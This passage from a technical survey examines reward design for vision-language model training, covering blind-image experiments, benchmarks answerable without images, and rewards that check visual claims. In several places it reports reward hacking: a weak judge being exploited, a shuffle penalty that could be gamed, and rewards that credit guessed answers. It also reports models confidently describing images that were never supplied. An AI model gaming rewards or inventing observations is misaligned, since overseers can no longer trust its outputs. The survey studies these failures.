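*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Geometry3K, with three runs per condition for the 3B model. Accuracy on new problems rose by 23.8 points after normal training and by 12.5 points after training on plain grey images. For a 7B model, grey images produced 78% of the gain from normal training. Training on grey images still produced about half of the 3B model's gain on problems for which the untrained model had already given a readable answer, so better formatting was not the main reason for the improvement.

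Two other tasks tested how well the 3B models read plots. In one, the plot marks a location and the model reads the value there. In the other, the question names a point, and the model must find it and read its coordinate. Each question comes with two images that have different answers, and the model must get both right. Accuracy on marked locations rose by 14.3 percentage points after normal training and by 13.8 after blind training. Accuracy on named points rose by only 1.8 percentage points after normal training and fell by 2.8 after blind training. Normal training therefore made the models better at reading marked values, a gain that did not require images, but did little to help them find the right point.

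Longer training can even damage that ability. In two 400-step runs that also trained the image encoder, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy on named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. These runs differed from the shorter ones in several ways, so length may not be the only cause. In the 7B model, by contrast, normal training raised accuracy on named points by 3.5 percentage points, while blind training produced no clear change.

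Results from physics are similar. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, used a language model to select about 8,000 training questions that need their images, then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them with either real or black images. Their test presents each problem in four versions, from one entirely in text to one entirely in an image:

| Training | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, all image | Gap |
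|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 points |
| Real images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 points |
| Black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 points |

Both kinds of training raised accuracy on every version, but the gap between text and image roughly doubled. If training had mainly improved diagram reading, the gap should have narrowed.

A model can learn from questions that nobody could solve without the diagram, because thousands of such questions share formulas, typical answers and patterns in their answer options that it can use during training. When Xiang and colleagues removed all the text as well as the images from the training questions, the gains nearly disappeared. On two other physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, real images did help the same model clearly more than black ones.

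There is also evidence that reinforcement learning improves how models use what they see. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) copied groups of layers from models trained by reinforcement learning into models with only supervised training, and found improvements mainly in reasoning and in the link between vision and reasoning.

### High scores without images

Models can also score well on many benchmarks when the test images are missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this on commercial models in *Mirage: The Illusion of Visual Understanding*, which is unrelated to the two benchmarks called MIRAGE. They define a "mirage" as a confident description of an image that the user never supplied. On 200 questions about missing images, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

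The researchers then ran four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with and without the images or video. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asking a model to guess, a common way to find questions that can be answered without the image, can therefore miss some of them.

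In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every commercial model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of images it could not process. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but rewarding only the final answer could reinforce reliance on the same patterns in the questions.

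The figure of 70–80% exaggerates how little the images matter, because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that guesses at random gets 50%. Ye and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy expected from chance:

$$\text{corrected share}=\frac{\text{accuracy without image}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy with image}-\text{chance}}$$

On the BLINK benchmark, an untrained 3B model scores 49.3% with images and 40.9% without. Chance alone gives 37.7%, so the model keeps only a little over a quarter of its above-chance accuracy when the images are removed. Without correcting for chance, that share would be 83%. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, the uncorrected share is about the same, at 85%, but the corrected share is 66%. MathVerse therefore depends much less on its images than BLINK does.

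Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. This filter removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On one of them, MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The filtered scores are useful for comparing those models, as the researchers intended, but they do not measure a model's visual ability.

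Some newer benchmarks have tasks that are much harder to guess. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6-astra scores 53.6% on the benchmark's 522 tasks with the images and videos, and 6.6% without them.

### When a shortcut forms, and when it reverses

Most of these studies compare models before and after training. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) instead tracks Qwen3-VL-8B during training on questions about videos. Xu tested the model on 640 separate multiple-choice questions about the order of actions and events, asking each question once with the original video and once with its frames shuffled. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not use the order of events.

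With an ordinary reward for a correct, properly formatted answer, about 75–78% of answers stayed the same until roughly step 16, and this share then rose to about 91% by around step 24. A second run with a different random seed gave almost identical results.

Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that stay the same when the frames are shuffled:

$$r=0.9\,a+0.1\,f-\lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and shuffling does not change it, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the reward for properly formatted responses, followed by the test results late in training.

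| | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: correct, changes after shuffling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward: correct, stays the same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward: wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Result: answers that stay the same | 91% | 67% | 48% |
| Result: accuracy on the original videos | 82% | 61% | 55% |

At $\lambda=1$, the shortcut formed and then partly reversed, with the share of unchanged answers rising to about 89% before falling to 67%. At $\lambda=2$, the penalty suppressed the shortcut earlier, but the results fluctuated more.

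The timing of the penalty also mattered. Xu took models from the run without a penalty and trained each for another 50 steps with $\lambda=1$. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty began before the sharp rise, but stayed between about 78% and 88% when it began after the shortcut was established.

Accuracy fell by 27 points between the weakest and strongest settings. Xu interprets the drop as the penalty removing accuracy that the shortcut had inflated. But the reward design could also explain it. At $\lambda=1$ or above, a wrong answer earns more than a correct one that stays the same when the frames are shuffled, so training discourages correct answers to any question that can be answered from a single frame. A model could also avoid the penalty by changing its answer whenever the frames look out of order.

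The study covers one model and one kind of visual information, the order of frames. Most answers were already insensitive to that order before the sharp rise, so the answer-only reward strengthened an existing tendency.

### Changing the questions instead of the reward

If models exploit clues in the questions, one remedy is to remove the clues and keep the simple reward. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It based three of them on the original question, on simpler questions about what the image shows, or on both. It wrote the fourth, "vision-grounded" question from the image alone, with instructions not to describe or hint at what the image shows.

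The wording of the new questions reveals little about the image, so it gives a model little help in guessing the answer. The model also cannot recall the answer from the original benchmark because the question is new. Without images, six open-weight models answered only about 1–9% of the new questions correctly. But they also scored just 5–9% on the original questions, so the new wording cannot be the only reason for the low scores.

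The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on each type of question, rewarding only correctness and format. Accuracy on new vision-grounded questions rose from 21.5% to 39.3%, and accuracy on the other three types rose by 17 to 27 points. On about 200 questions from other sources, the original model scored 40.9% and the trained versions scored 48.6% to 58.4%. The version trained on rewritten versions of the original questions scored highest on this set, above the one trained on vision-grounded questions.

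These results show that an answer-only reward can improve accuracy on questions that need the image, but the evidence is limited. The tests on the four question types used only 100 images, and Singla and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from better formatting. Their main experiments also didn't include a blind-trained model for comparison, so they can't show how much the model learned from the training images.

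To make that comparison, Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Each question came with a pair of plots that differed in one fact. In one pair, the lowest point moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), which changes the answer from −1 to 6. Other pairs change which point is lowest, or alter the plot without changing the answer.

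With no image, an untrained 7B model answered 0.3% of these questions correctly. At that rate, about 1.5% of groups of five rollouts would contain at least one correct answer, compared with about 40% in the Geometry3K example. Training without images therefore had almost no traces to reinforce that reached the right answer by luck.

Half of the reward was for the answer and half for the format. On plots with 20 points, more than any plot in training had, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training blind, without the real images, produced essentially no gain after 30 steps. Over four pairs of runs, the models trained on real images finished an average of 35 percentage points ahead of those trained blind.

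In a further test, the researchers restored the shortcut by adding a written description of each plot to the training prompt alongside the image, so the model could often find the answer in the text. The model still earned nearly the maximum reward, but its score on images alone rose by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 points when it trained without the descriptions.

Such questions can be mixed with ordinary data. When they made up a third of the training data, accuracy on the 20-point plots rose by 27.5 percentage points, compared with 33.0 when they made up all of it. The mixture also preserved accuracy on ordinary questions, whereas training only on plots lowered it from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training only on ordinary data did not improve accuracy on the plots.

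It is unknown whether this works as well for photographs. With synthetic plots, it is easy to change one fact and know the correct answer, which is much harder with natural images. Better questions also only require the model to be right about the facts the answer depends on, so its trace could still mention, say, a teapot that isn't in the image.

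## Rewards that check visual claims against the image

To penalise a model for mentioning a teapot that isn't in the photograph, a reward has to check the reasoning trace itself. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the trace into claims that each state one fact. "Three white cups stand to the right of a blue one" becomes "three cups are white", "one cup is blue" and "the white cups are to the right of the blue one".
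2. Discard claims with no visual content, such as "three is more than one".
3. Compare each remaining claim with the image or with a trusted description of it.
4. Turn the verdicts into a score.

Earlier rewards were coarser. Reinforcement learning for captioning rewarded overall similarity to human captions, as in the CIDEr experiments described above. In 2023, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* gave the reward model additional facts about each image, such as captions. From 2025, several methods used language models to check individual facts during training.

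### Why the share of correct claims is a poor reward

The simplest score is precision, the share of a trace's visual claims that the image supports. Suppose one trace contains eight visual claims, six of them correct, and another contains three safe claims, all correct. The first scores 0.75 and the second 1.0, although the first has twice as many correct claims. If these are the only two rollouts in a group and both reach the correct answer, GRPO gives the detailed one an advantage of −1 and the cautious one +1, so a model can raise its reward by making fewer claims.

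The alternative is coverage, the share of expected facts that the trace mentions, as in AMBER's Cover score. If there are ten expected facts, including all the correct claims above, the detailed trace scores 0.6 and the cautious one 0.3. But coverage doesn't penalize false claims. An F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, gives the detailed trace 0.67 and the cautious one 0.46.

### Rewarding the facts that a trace mentions

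Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) rewarded coverage in *Perception-R1*. (Another 2025 paper uses the same name for a different method.) They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K with an answer-only reward, and had annotators read its traces for 50 MathVista problems. Training raised correct answers from 30 to 38, but traces without a serious perception error rose only from 22 to 24. Correct answers whose traces contained such an error rose from 11 to 15. The sample is small, but the result fits the blind-training experiments, in which much of the gain did not depend on the images.

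To build the reward, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Geometry3K training problems and kept the 1,442 that it answered correctly. A text-only model then extracted the visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10". Facts taken from a solution are more likely to matter to the question than facts taken from a general description of the image. A solution can misread the diagram and still reach the correct answer, but a manual check of 100 samples found minor errors in only four.

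The procedure's second step discards non-visual claims, and how many it discards depends on the dataset. The researchers classified the facts extracted from samples of two geometry datasets. In Geometry3K, 82% of the facts could come only from the image, compared with 25% in GeoQA+, where the rest came from the question's text or required some reasoning. Without the second step, a reward built on GeoQA+ would have mostly encouraged the model to restate the question and to reason.

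During training, a text-only judge model reads each rollout and decides whether it accurately states each of the $m$ reference facts. If $o_j$ is 1 when it states fact $j$ and 0 when it does not, the visual reward is

$$r_v=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}o_j$$

The total reward adds $r_v$, with a weight of 0.7, to the rewards for the answer and the format. It also includes a penalty for repeated phrases, because the visual reward made responses more repetitive.

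This formula does not penalise false additions. If the reference facts are "three cups are white" and "one cup is blue", a trace that states both and mentions a teapot that isn't in the image still gets the full visual reward. The method encourages a model to read the relevant parts of an image correctly, but does little to stop it from inventing other things.

The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general visual reasoning, calculated from the published results.

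| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% |
| Answer-only reward | 50.6% |
| With repetition penalty | 51.7% |
| With visual reward | 51.6% |
| With both | 53.0% |

The full method gained 2.4 points over the answer-only reward, but the repetition penalty alone achieved almost half of that, so the visual reward contributed between 1.0 and 1.4 points. The human check of traces is more direct evidence that perception improved. On the same 50 problems, the fully trained model perceived the diagram correctly in eight more cases than the original model, while the model trained with the answer-only reward did so in two more.

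Changing the weight of the visual reward from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference, with averages staying between 52.5% and 53.0%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalisation. If all the rollouts in a group have the correct answer and format, only the visual reward differs between them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight.

The quality of the judge mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of the usual 32-billion one, the visual reward rose quickly and levelled off early, and the trained model did worse than the original on MathVerse and MathVision. The researchers see this as a sign of reward hacking. They also simulated random errors by reversing 20% of the judge's verdicts, which lowered the average score to 51.5%. They call this robust because answer-only training scores 50.6%. But the repetition penalty scores at least as high without any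 visual reward, so the errors may have removed most of the benefit.

### Comparing whole traces

For *PaLMR*, Li and colleagues first tried scoring claims one at a time, but found that the judge was accurate mainly on traces that were essentially correct and unreliable on partly correct ones. This is a serious limitation because a reward has to tell imperfect traces apart.

The judge compares two traces instead of scoring one. It sees the new rollout and a fixed reference response, chosen from several attempts by the original model. The judge, a text-only model (Qwen3-30B-A3B), reads both alongside Gemini's description of the image and picks the one that fits the description better. In a test on 100 responses to geometry problems, comparing traces matched human judgements more often than scoring them singly did, with over 88% agreement for the best judge.

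The verdict then acts as a gate on the rest of the reward:

$$R=S_{\mathrm{vis}}\,(0.9\,S_{\mathrm{ans}}+0.1\,S_{\mathrm{fmt}})$$

Here $S_{\mathrm{vis}}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the rollout to the reference and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms score the answer and the format. In the earlier group of four rollouts, two are correct and one of those mentions a teapot. If the judge rejects only that one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the advantages are about +1.72, −0.74, −0.49 and −0.49. The gate therefore discourages the faulty rollout more strongly than a wrong answer, whereas the earlier deduction of 0.5 left it with a positive advantage. PEARL, another method from 2025, also uses a gate, but bases it on a checklist that tests the model's perception of the image.

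PaLMR's gate tests whether a rollout beats the reference response, not whether it is free of errors. A trace with a false claim can therefore pass if the reference is worse, and an accurate trace can fail if the reference is just as accurate. The judge's instructions also list helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, so some verdicts may depend little on the image.

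Li and colleagues trained several models on about 4,700 problems covering charts, geometry, science and photographs. The baseline used the same problems with an answer-only reward. The results on HallusionBench were:

| Model | Before training | Answer-only reward | PaLMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.1% | 70.1% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.5% | 75.3% | 75.2% |

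The benefit over answer-only training falls from 4.2 points for the first model to zero for the newest. The researchers attribute this to the reference responses, which came from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Once a model almost always beats its references, the gate is almost always open, so the reward effectively depends only on the answer. Stronger references might restore the benefit, but they would need replacing as the model improves.

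The paper also reports that PaLMR beats Perception-R1, and treats this as evidence that comparing traces works better than scoring facts one by one. But two papers use the name Perception-R1. The description of the model matches the method of Xiao and colleagues, while the citation is to the other paper, so it is unclear which model PaLMR was compared with.

Judging every rollout also made each training step take 37.5% longer than with the answer-only reward, when four GPUs ran the model and four ran the judge. Nearly all of the extra time came from the explanation that the judge generates before its verdict.

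### Counting omissions as errors

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses the conflict between precision and coverage, although it trains a model to write long captions rather than reasoning traces. A judge model receives the image, the new caption and a reference caption written by Gemini 3 Pro. It lists the points on which the captions differ, checks each one against the image, and records any error in either caption. The reward therefore does not penalize correct details that the reference lacks, or contradictions of the reference where the reference is wrong.

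The judge assigns each error one of three severity levels: 1 for style, 2 for missing or incomplete details, and 3 for false claims. The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6, so an omission carries a smaller penalty than a hallucination.

The method has two versions of the reward. Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the weighted total of errors in the new caption, $E_B$ the same total for the reference, and $w_{\max}$ the largest weight. Then

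$$R_{\mathrm{own}}=1-\frac{E_A}{w_{\max}D}\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac12-\frac{E_A-E_B}{2\,w_{\max}D}$$

The first version counts only the model's errors, while the second also credits the model for errors in the reference. Both give a neutral reward if the judge finds no differences, so that a short, vague caption cannot earn the full reward by leaving nothing to dispute.

Suppose the reference caption contains eight facts. A long caption contains four of them, two correct details missing from the reference, and two false claims. A short caption contains three of the eight facts and nothing else.

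| | Long caption | Short caption |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 2 | 0 |
| Reference facts missed | 4 | 5 |
| Correct details that the reference lacks | 2 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| $R_{\mathrm{own}}$ | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| $R_{\mathrm{rel}}$ | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The short caption scores higher on precision, while the long one scores higher on both new rewards, but only because of its two added details. If the long caption's six correct claims all came from the reference, it would miss only two reference facts, yet its $R_{\mathrm{own}}$ would drop to 0.11, below the short caption's 0.22. This is because both formulas divide by the number of differences, so they measure the average severity of the errors rather than their total. The new rewards credit a model for correct details that the reference lacks, but they do not guarantee that a more complete caption scores higher.

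In experiments, the method preserved coverage better than asking the judge for a single overall score. The model was a version of Qwen3-VL-32B already fine-tuned on captions by Gemini, and training used 10,000 images with eight captions per image. In the comparison runs, the same judge scored each caption from 0 to 10, with or without seeing the reference. Although the judge was told to consider coverage, the captions became much shorter, with fewer hallucinations but more missing facts.

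The difference also appeared on CAPability, a separate captioning benchmark. Average F1 was 69.5 before reinforcement learning. It rose to 71.5 with the relative reward, stayed about the same at 69.3 with the version that counts only the model's own errors, and fell to 65.8 with the overall score and no reference. F1 for the number of objects was 44.1 before reinforcement learning and 49.8, 45.6 and 31.1 after it with the same three rewards, respectively. The drop to 31.1 shows how a reward can reduce hallucination by discouraging the model from counting at all.

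Changing the severity weights in the relative reward shows the trade-off most clearly. The table gives the average number of hallucinations and missing facts per caption for 160 images with human reference captions.

| Weights for style, omission and false claim | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Moving from equal weights to the strongest weights removed 0.86 hallucinations per caption and added 0.43 missing facts, or about two fewer hallucinations per additional omission. No setting reduced both hallucinations and omissions. The best weights depend on the use. For a reasoning trace, an omission matters only if the missing fact is needed to answer the question, so the reference should probably contain only relevant facts, as in Xiao and colleagues' method.

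A model can also avoid false claims by hedging, such as by calling a cup "possibly blue" or "blue or green". The judge's instructions treat this as an error when the image is clear. A program also counts hedging phrases, allows about one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by roughly 0.9 for each extra one. Adding this penalty reduced hedging phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, with little change in hallucinations or missing facts.

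The same Gemini model judged captions in training and in the test on 160 images, so the test could miss the same errors as the reward. Human experts agreed with 87% of about 300 of its labels, but checking labels does not reveal every error that the judge failed to label, and it did miss some. When it evaluated the same captions without the human reference captions, it found 0.97 hallucinations per caption instead of 1.52. A reference helps a judge notice what to check, even when it can see the image. Agreement with a second judge, GPT-5.2, was moderate for hallucinations (a correlation of 0.54) and weaker for missing facts (0.33).

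### Penalising only the faulty words

The methods above give each rollout a single score, so one false claim lowers the reward for every accurate sentence around it. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, try to penalise only the false claim. They trained a separate model, Perceval, to take an image, a question and a response and copy out the phrases that misdescribe the image.

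Perceval's training data came mainly from visual search, in which a model must find a small object in a large image. Qwen2.5-VL wrote the responses, which contained natural mistakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the errors. The researchers then fine-tuned versions of Perceval with 3 and 7 billion parameters to reproduce those labels.

During reinforcement learning, a program finds the flagged phrases in the rollout and changes the advantage of their tokens:

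$$A'_{i,t}=A_i-\alpha\,m_{i,t}\,|A_i|$$

Here $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of rollout $i$, $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if token $t$ belongs to a flagged phrase and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, which Min and colleagues set to 0.1. If a rollout with an advantage of +1 describes an invented teapot, the tokens in that phrase get +0.9 and all the others keep +1; with an advantage of −1, the teapot tokens get −1.1.

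The penalty is mild. If the answer is correct and the advantage positive, the update still makes the hallucinated words more probable, but 10% less strongly. Even the maximum penalty, $\alpha=1$, would only reduce their advantage to zero. If every rollout in the group is correct, all the advantages are zero and so are the penalties. The method then cannot separate good traces from bad ones, though the coverage reward of Xiao and colleagues still can.

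It nevertheless improved accuracy on most benchmarks. The researchers applied Perceval only to training questions about perception and used ordinary GRPO for the rest, such as mathematics. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (visual search) | 80.1% | 83.3% | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| BLINK (basic perception) | 49.1% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
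| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 23.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.3% | 86.5% | 85.2% | 84.4% |

The gains on mathematics suggest that better perception carried over to questions for which Perceval gave no feedback. But some of the differences are small. On V*, which has 191 questions, the 3B model answered only six more correctly.

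With a stronger penalty ($\alpha=0.3$), the 3B model scored slightly below ordinary GRPO on three of four benchmarks. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because a high penalty also discourages the harmless words in a flagged phrase, such as articles and prepositions.

These results measure accuracy, and the only direct measure of hallucination comes from Perceval itself. The share of responses it flagged fell early in training and then levelled off. The researchers argue that a model exploiting Perceval's weaknesses would have kept lowering this share, so the plateau is evidence of real improvement. This evidence is weak because the share leaves out errors that Perceval misses.

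Perceval identifies where an error begins, so it is also useful after training. A program can cut a response off just before the first flagged phrase and have the model continue from there. With up to 16 attempts, this raised the 3B model's accuracy on V* to 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for taking the most common answer from 16 responses.

### Rewarding a model for finding the evidence

Checking is easier if the model has to show where its evidence is, for example by drawing boxes around objects, as in Faithful GRPO. The usual measure of how well a box matches its reference is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share 5,000 square pixels and cover 15,000, for a score of one third.

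TreeVGR, the model from *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025), is trained with a reward of this kind. Among several tested models that output bounding boxes with their reasoning, those with more accurate boxes also tended to answer more questions correctly. This correlation doesn't show that better boxes cause better answers, since a stronger model may be better at both. In a separate test, hiding the boxed objects lowered every tested model's accuracy, which shows that those objects matter for answering the questions.

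Rewards based on bounding boxes need no judge model, but they check only location. A model can draw a perfect box around a blue cup and then call the cup green. These rewards also face the conflict between precision and coverage, because a model can draw only the easiest box if the reward measures just how well its boxes match the reference boxes, or scatter boxes everywhere if the reward counts just how many reference boxes it finds. A good box reward has to penalise both missed objects and unnecessary boxes.

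The evidence can also be text. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VisRAG2.0*, trained a model to answer questions using several document pages that a search system retrieves, some of which may be irrelevant. The model first writes down what each page contributes, or "no relevant information", and only then reasons about the answer. The visual reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{perception}}=\frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

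For a relevant page, $w_i$ is a constant $k$, and $r_i$ is $k$ times the F1 score between the model's evidence and the reference evidence. For an irrelevant page, $w_i$ is 1, and $r_i$ is 1 if the model reports that there is no relevant information and 0 otherwise.

The constant $k$ guards against a model that reports too little. If one page in three is relevant, a model that dismisses all three earns $2/(k+2)$, which is 0.67 when $k=1$ and 0.33 when $k=4$. The F1 score also helps because it penalises both missing and unnecessary evidence.

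The reference evidence came from a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, not from human annotators. Sun and colleagues kept its output only if it reached the correct answer and cited exactly the right pages. A manual check of 100 cases found no noticeable problems.

The rewards also apply to different tokens. The visual reward applies only to the part of the response where the model observes the pages and records evidence, while the answer reward applies only to the reasoning and the answer. The format reward applies to the whole response. A model that reads a chart correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake can therefore get a positive signal for the reading and a negative one for the arithmetic.

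An ablation study compared four ways of training the 7-billion-parameter model, with five runs of each. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions about charts, slides and other documents, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, no visual reward | 67.1% ± 1.6 |
| Evidence first, no visual reward | 69.9% ± 1.9 |
| Evidence first, visual reward on all tokens | 70.9% ± 2.0 |
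| Evidence first, each reward on its own tokens | 74.9% ± 0.8 |

Writing down the evidence first gained 2.8 points, even without a reward for doing it well. Applying the visual reward to the whole response gained only one more point, which is less than the variation between runs. Applying each reward only to the relevant tokens gained another four, so for this model, choosing which tokens to reward mattered more than adding the visual reward.

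## Rewards that need no reference description of the image

Checking visual claims against a reference requires a description or a set of labels for every training image. Other rewards rely on the model's own behaviour. Some test whether the model's description contains enough information to answer the question. Others compare its predictions with and without the image, or track its perception, confidence or attention as it reasons. These rewards often take little compute, but a model can score well on them while describing things that are not in the image.

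### Answering from the description alone

If a reader who can't see a photograph can answer a question about it from a description, the description probably contains the facts that matter. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, turned this idea into a reward, with the model as its own reader. Training uses two passes:

1. The model receives the image and the question. It writes a description, its reasoning and an answer, each in its own section. The answer reward is 1 if the answer is correct.
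2. The same model receives the question and the description, but not the image, and answers again. The visual reward is 1 if this second answer is correct.

If $c$ is the description, $q$ the question, $f_\theta$ the model and $a^*$ the correct answer, the visual reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{visual}}=\mathbb{I}\big[f_\theta(c,q)=a^*\big]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both passes also earn a small reward for following the format.

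Adding the two rewards together would hide which pass went wrong, so Vision-SR1 keeps them apart. Each pass has its own advantage and its own KL penalty, and the two losses count equally:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i,t}\Big(A^{(i)}_{\mathrm{ans}}\log\pi_\theta(a^{(i)}_{\mathrm{ans},t})+A^{(i)}_{\mathrm{visual}}\log\pi_\theta(a^{(i)}_{\mathrm{visual},t})\Big)$$

Here $B$ is the number of rollouts, $a_{\mathrm{ans},t}$ is token $t$ of the first pass and $a_{\mathrm{visual},t}$ is token $t$ of the second. In the second pass, the description is part of the prompt, so the visual advantage does not affect its tokens. Unless the code differs from the formula, the visual reward trains the model to reason from a description, while only the answer reward trains it to write one. Li and colleagues note that the self-reward implicitly rewards reasoning about text. On MATH-500, a set of text-only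 mathematics problems, their 7B model scored 70.8% after Vision-SR1 training and 68.2% after answer-only training.

The table shows accuracy on HallusionBench. Both kinds of training used the same 47,000 examples.

| Model | Before training | Answer-only reward | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.1% | 67.4% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 71.9% | 74.3% | 75.6% |

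Vision-SR1 gained 0.9 to 2.3 points over the answer-only reward, or about 10 to 26 questions if the test used all 1,129. Its much larger gains over the untrained Qwen models are weaker evidence of reduced hallucination. The untrained 3B model's score of 27.1% is far below chance, so unreadable answers probably lowered it more than misread images did.

Li and colleagues also measured a "language shortcut rate", the share of all questions that the model answers correctly even though Gemini 2.5 Flash cannot reach the answer from the description alone. For the 7B model, the paper gives an average of 9.8% with the self-reward and 10.1% without it, but the scores it lists for the seven benchmarks average 8.7% in both cases. For the 3B model, the listed scores average 8.4% with the self-reward and 9.1% without it. The reward therefore had little effect on the shortcuts it was meant to reduce.

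Vision-SR1 needs no additional GPUs because it uses no second model, but the extra pass takes time. The paper reports the overhead as 10–15% in one place and roughly 20% in another. Its timings for a 7B model (10.5 hours for ordinary GRPO and 13 hours for two passes) work out to 24%.

### A separate reader

In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) use a separate language model to test captions. The model in training first plans which parts of the image to look at, then writes a caption of them, reasons and answers. The language model sees only the caption and the question. The caption earns a reward if the language model answers correctly, and nothing otherwise.

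Using a separate model to read the description takes more computing power, but it removes the risk that a model reading its own descriptions will drift towards wording that only it interprets correctly.

The full method also trains only on questions for which the reward varies most between responses, and it adds a loss meant to stop training examples from interfering with one another. An ablation study varied the caption and its reward. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on POPE and on VideoHallucer, a test of hallucination about videos.

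| Training | POPE | VideoHallucer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 46.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 83.6 | 42.3 |
| Pan and colleagues' method without captions | 85.2 | 47.6 |
| With captions, but no reward for them | 86.6 | 48.6 |
| With captions and the caption reward | 88.7 | 50.8 |

Ordinary GRPO made hallucination worse on both POPE and VideoHallucer. Having the model write a caption raised scores by 1.4 and 1.0 points, respectively, and rewarding the caption raised them by another 2.1 and 2.2. These results are better evidence that the reward helps than Vision-SR1's HallusionBench results, which do not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of writing a description first.

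The caption reward was less useful on hard questions. It rose steadily during training on questions the model sometimes answered correctly, but stayed low on those it usually got wrong.

### A sufficient description can be false

Both papers treat a description that leads to the correct answer as an accurate one. Li and colleagues call it "visually faithful", and Pan and colleagues say that it matches the image. But sufficiency and accuracy are different properties. In the earlier photograph of one blue cup and three white ones, the question was whether the white cups outnumber the blue ones, and the answer was yes. A model could describe the photograph in any of these ways:

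| Description | Accurate? | Leads to "yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| Three cups are white and one is blue. | Yes | Yes |
| Two cups are white and one is blue. | No | Yes |
| Three cups are white, one is blue, and a teapot stands behind them. | No | Yes |
| There are more white cups than blue ones. | Yes | Yes |
| Four cups stand in a row, with a blue one at the left end. | Yes | Not reliably |

The descriptions with the miscount and the invented teapot both get the full reward, as does "There are more white cups than blue ones", which only states the answer. If a model guesses the answer from the wording of the question and puts that guess in the description, the reader will repeat it, and the sufficiency test will reward the language shortcut it was supposed to prevent.

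The last description is accurate but omits the colours of the other three cups. A reader who guesses will still answer a yes/no question correctly about half the time, so an uninformative description often earns the reward too.

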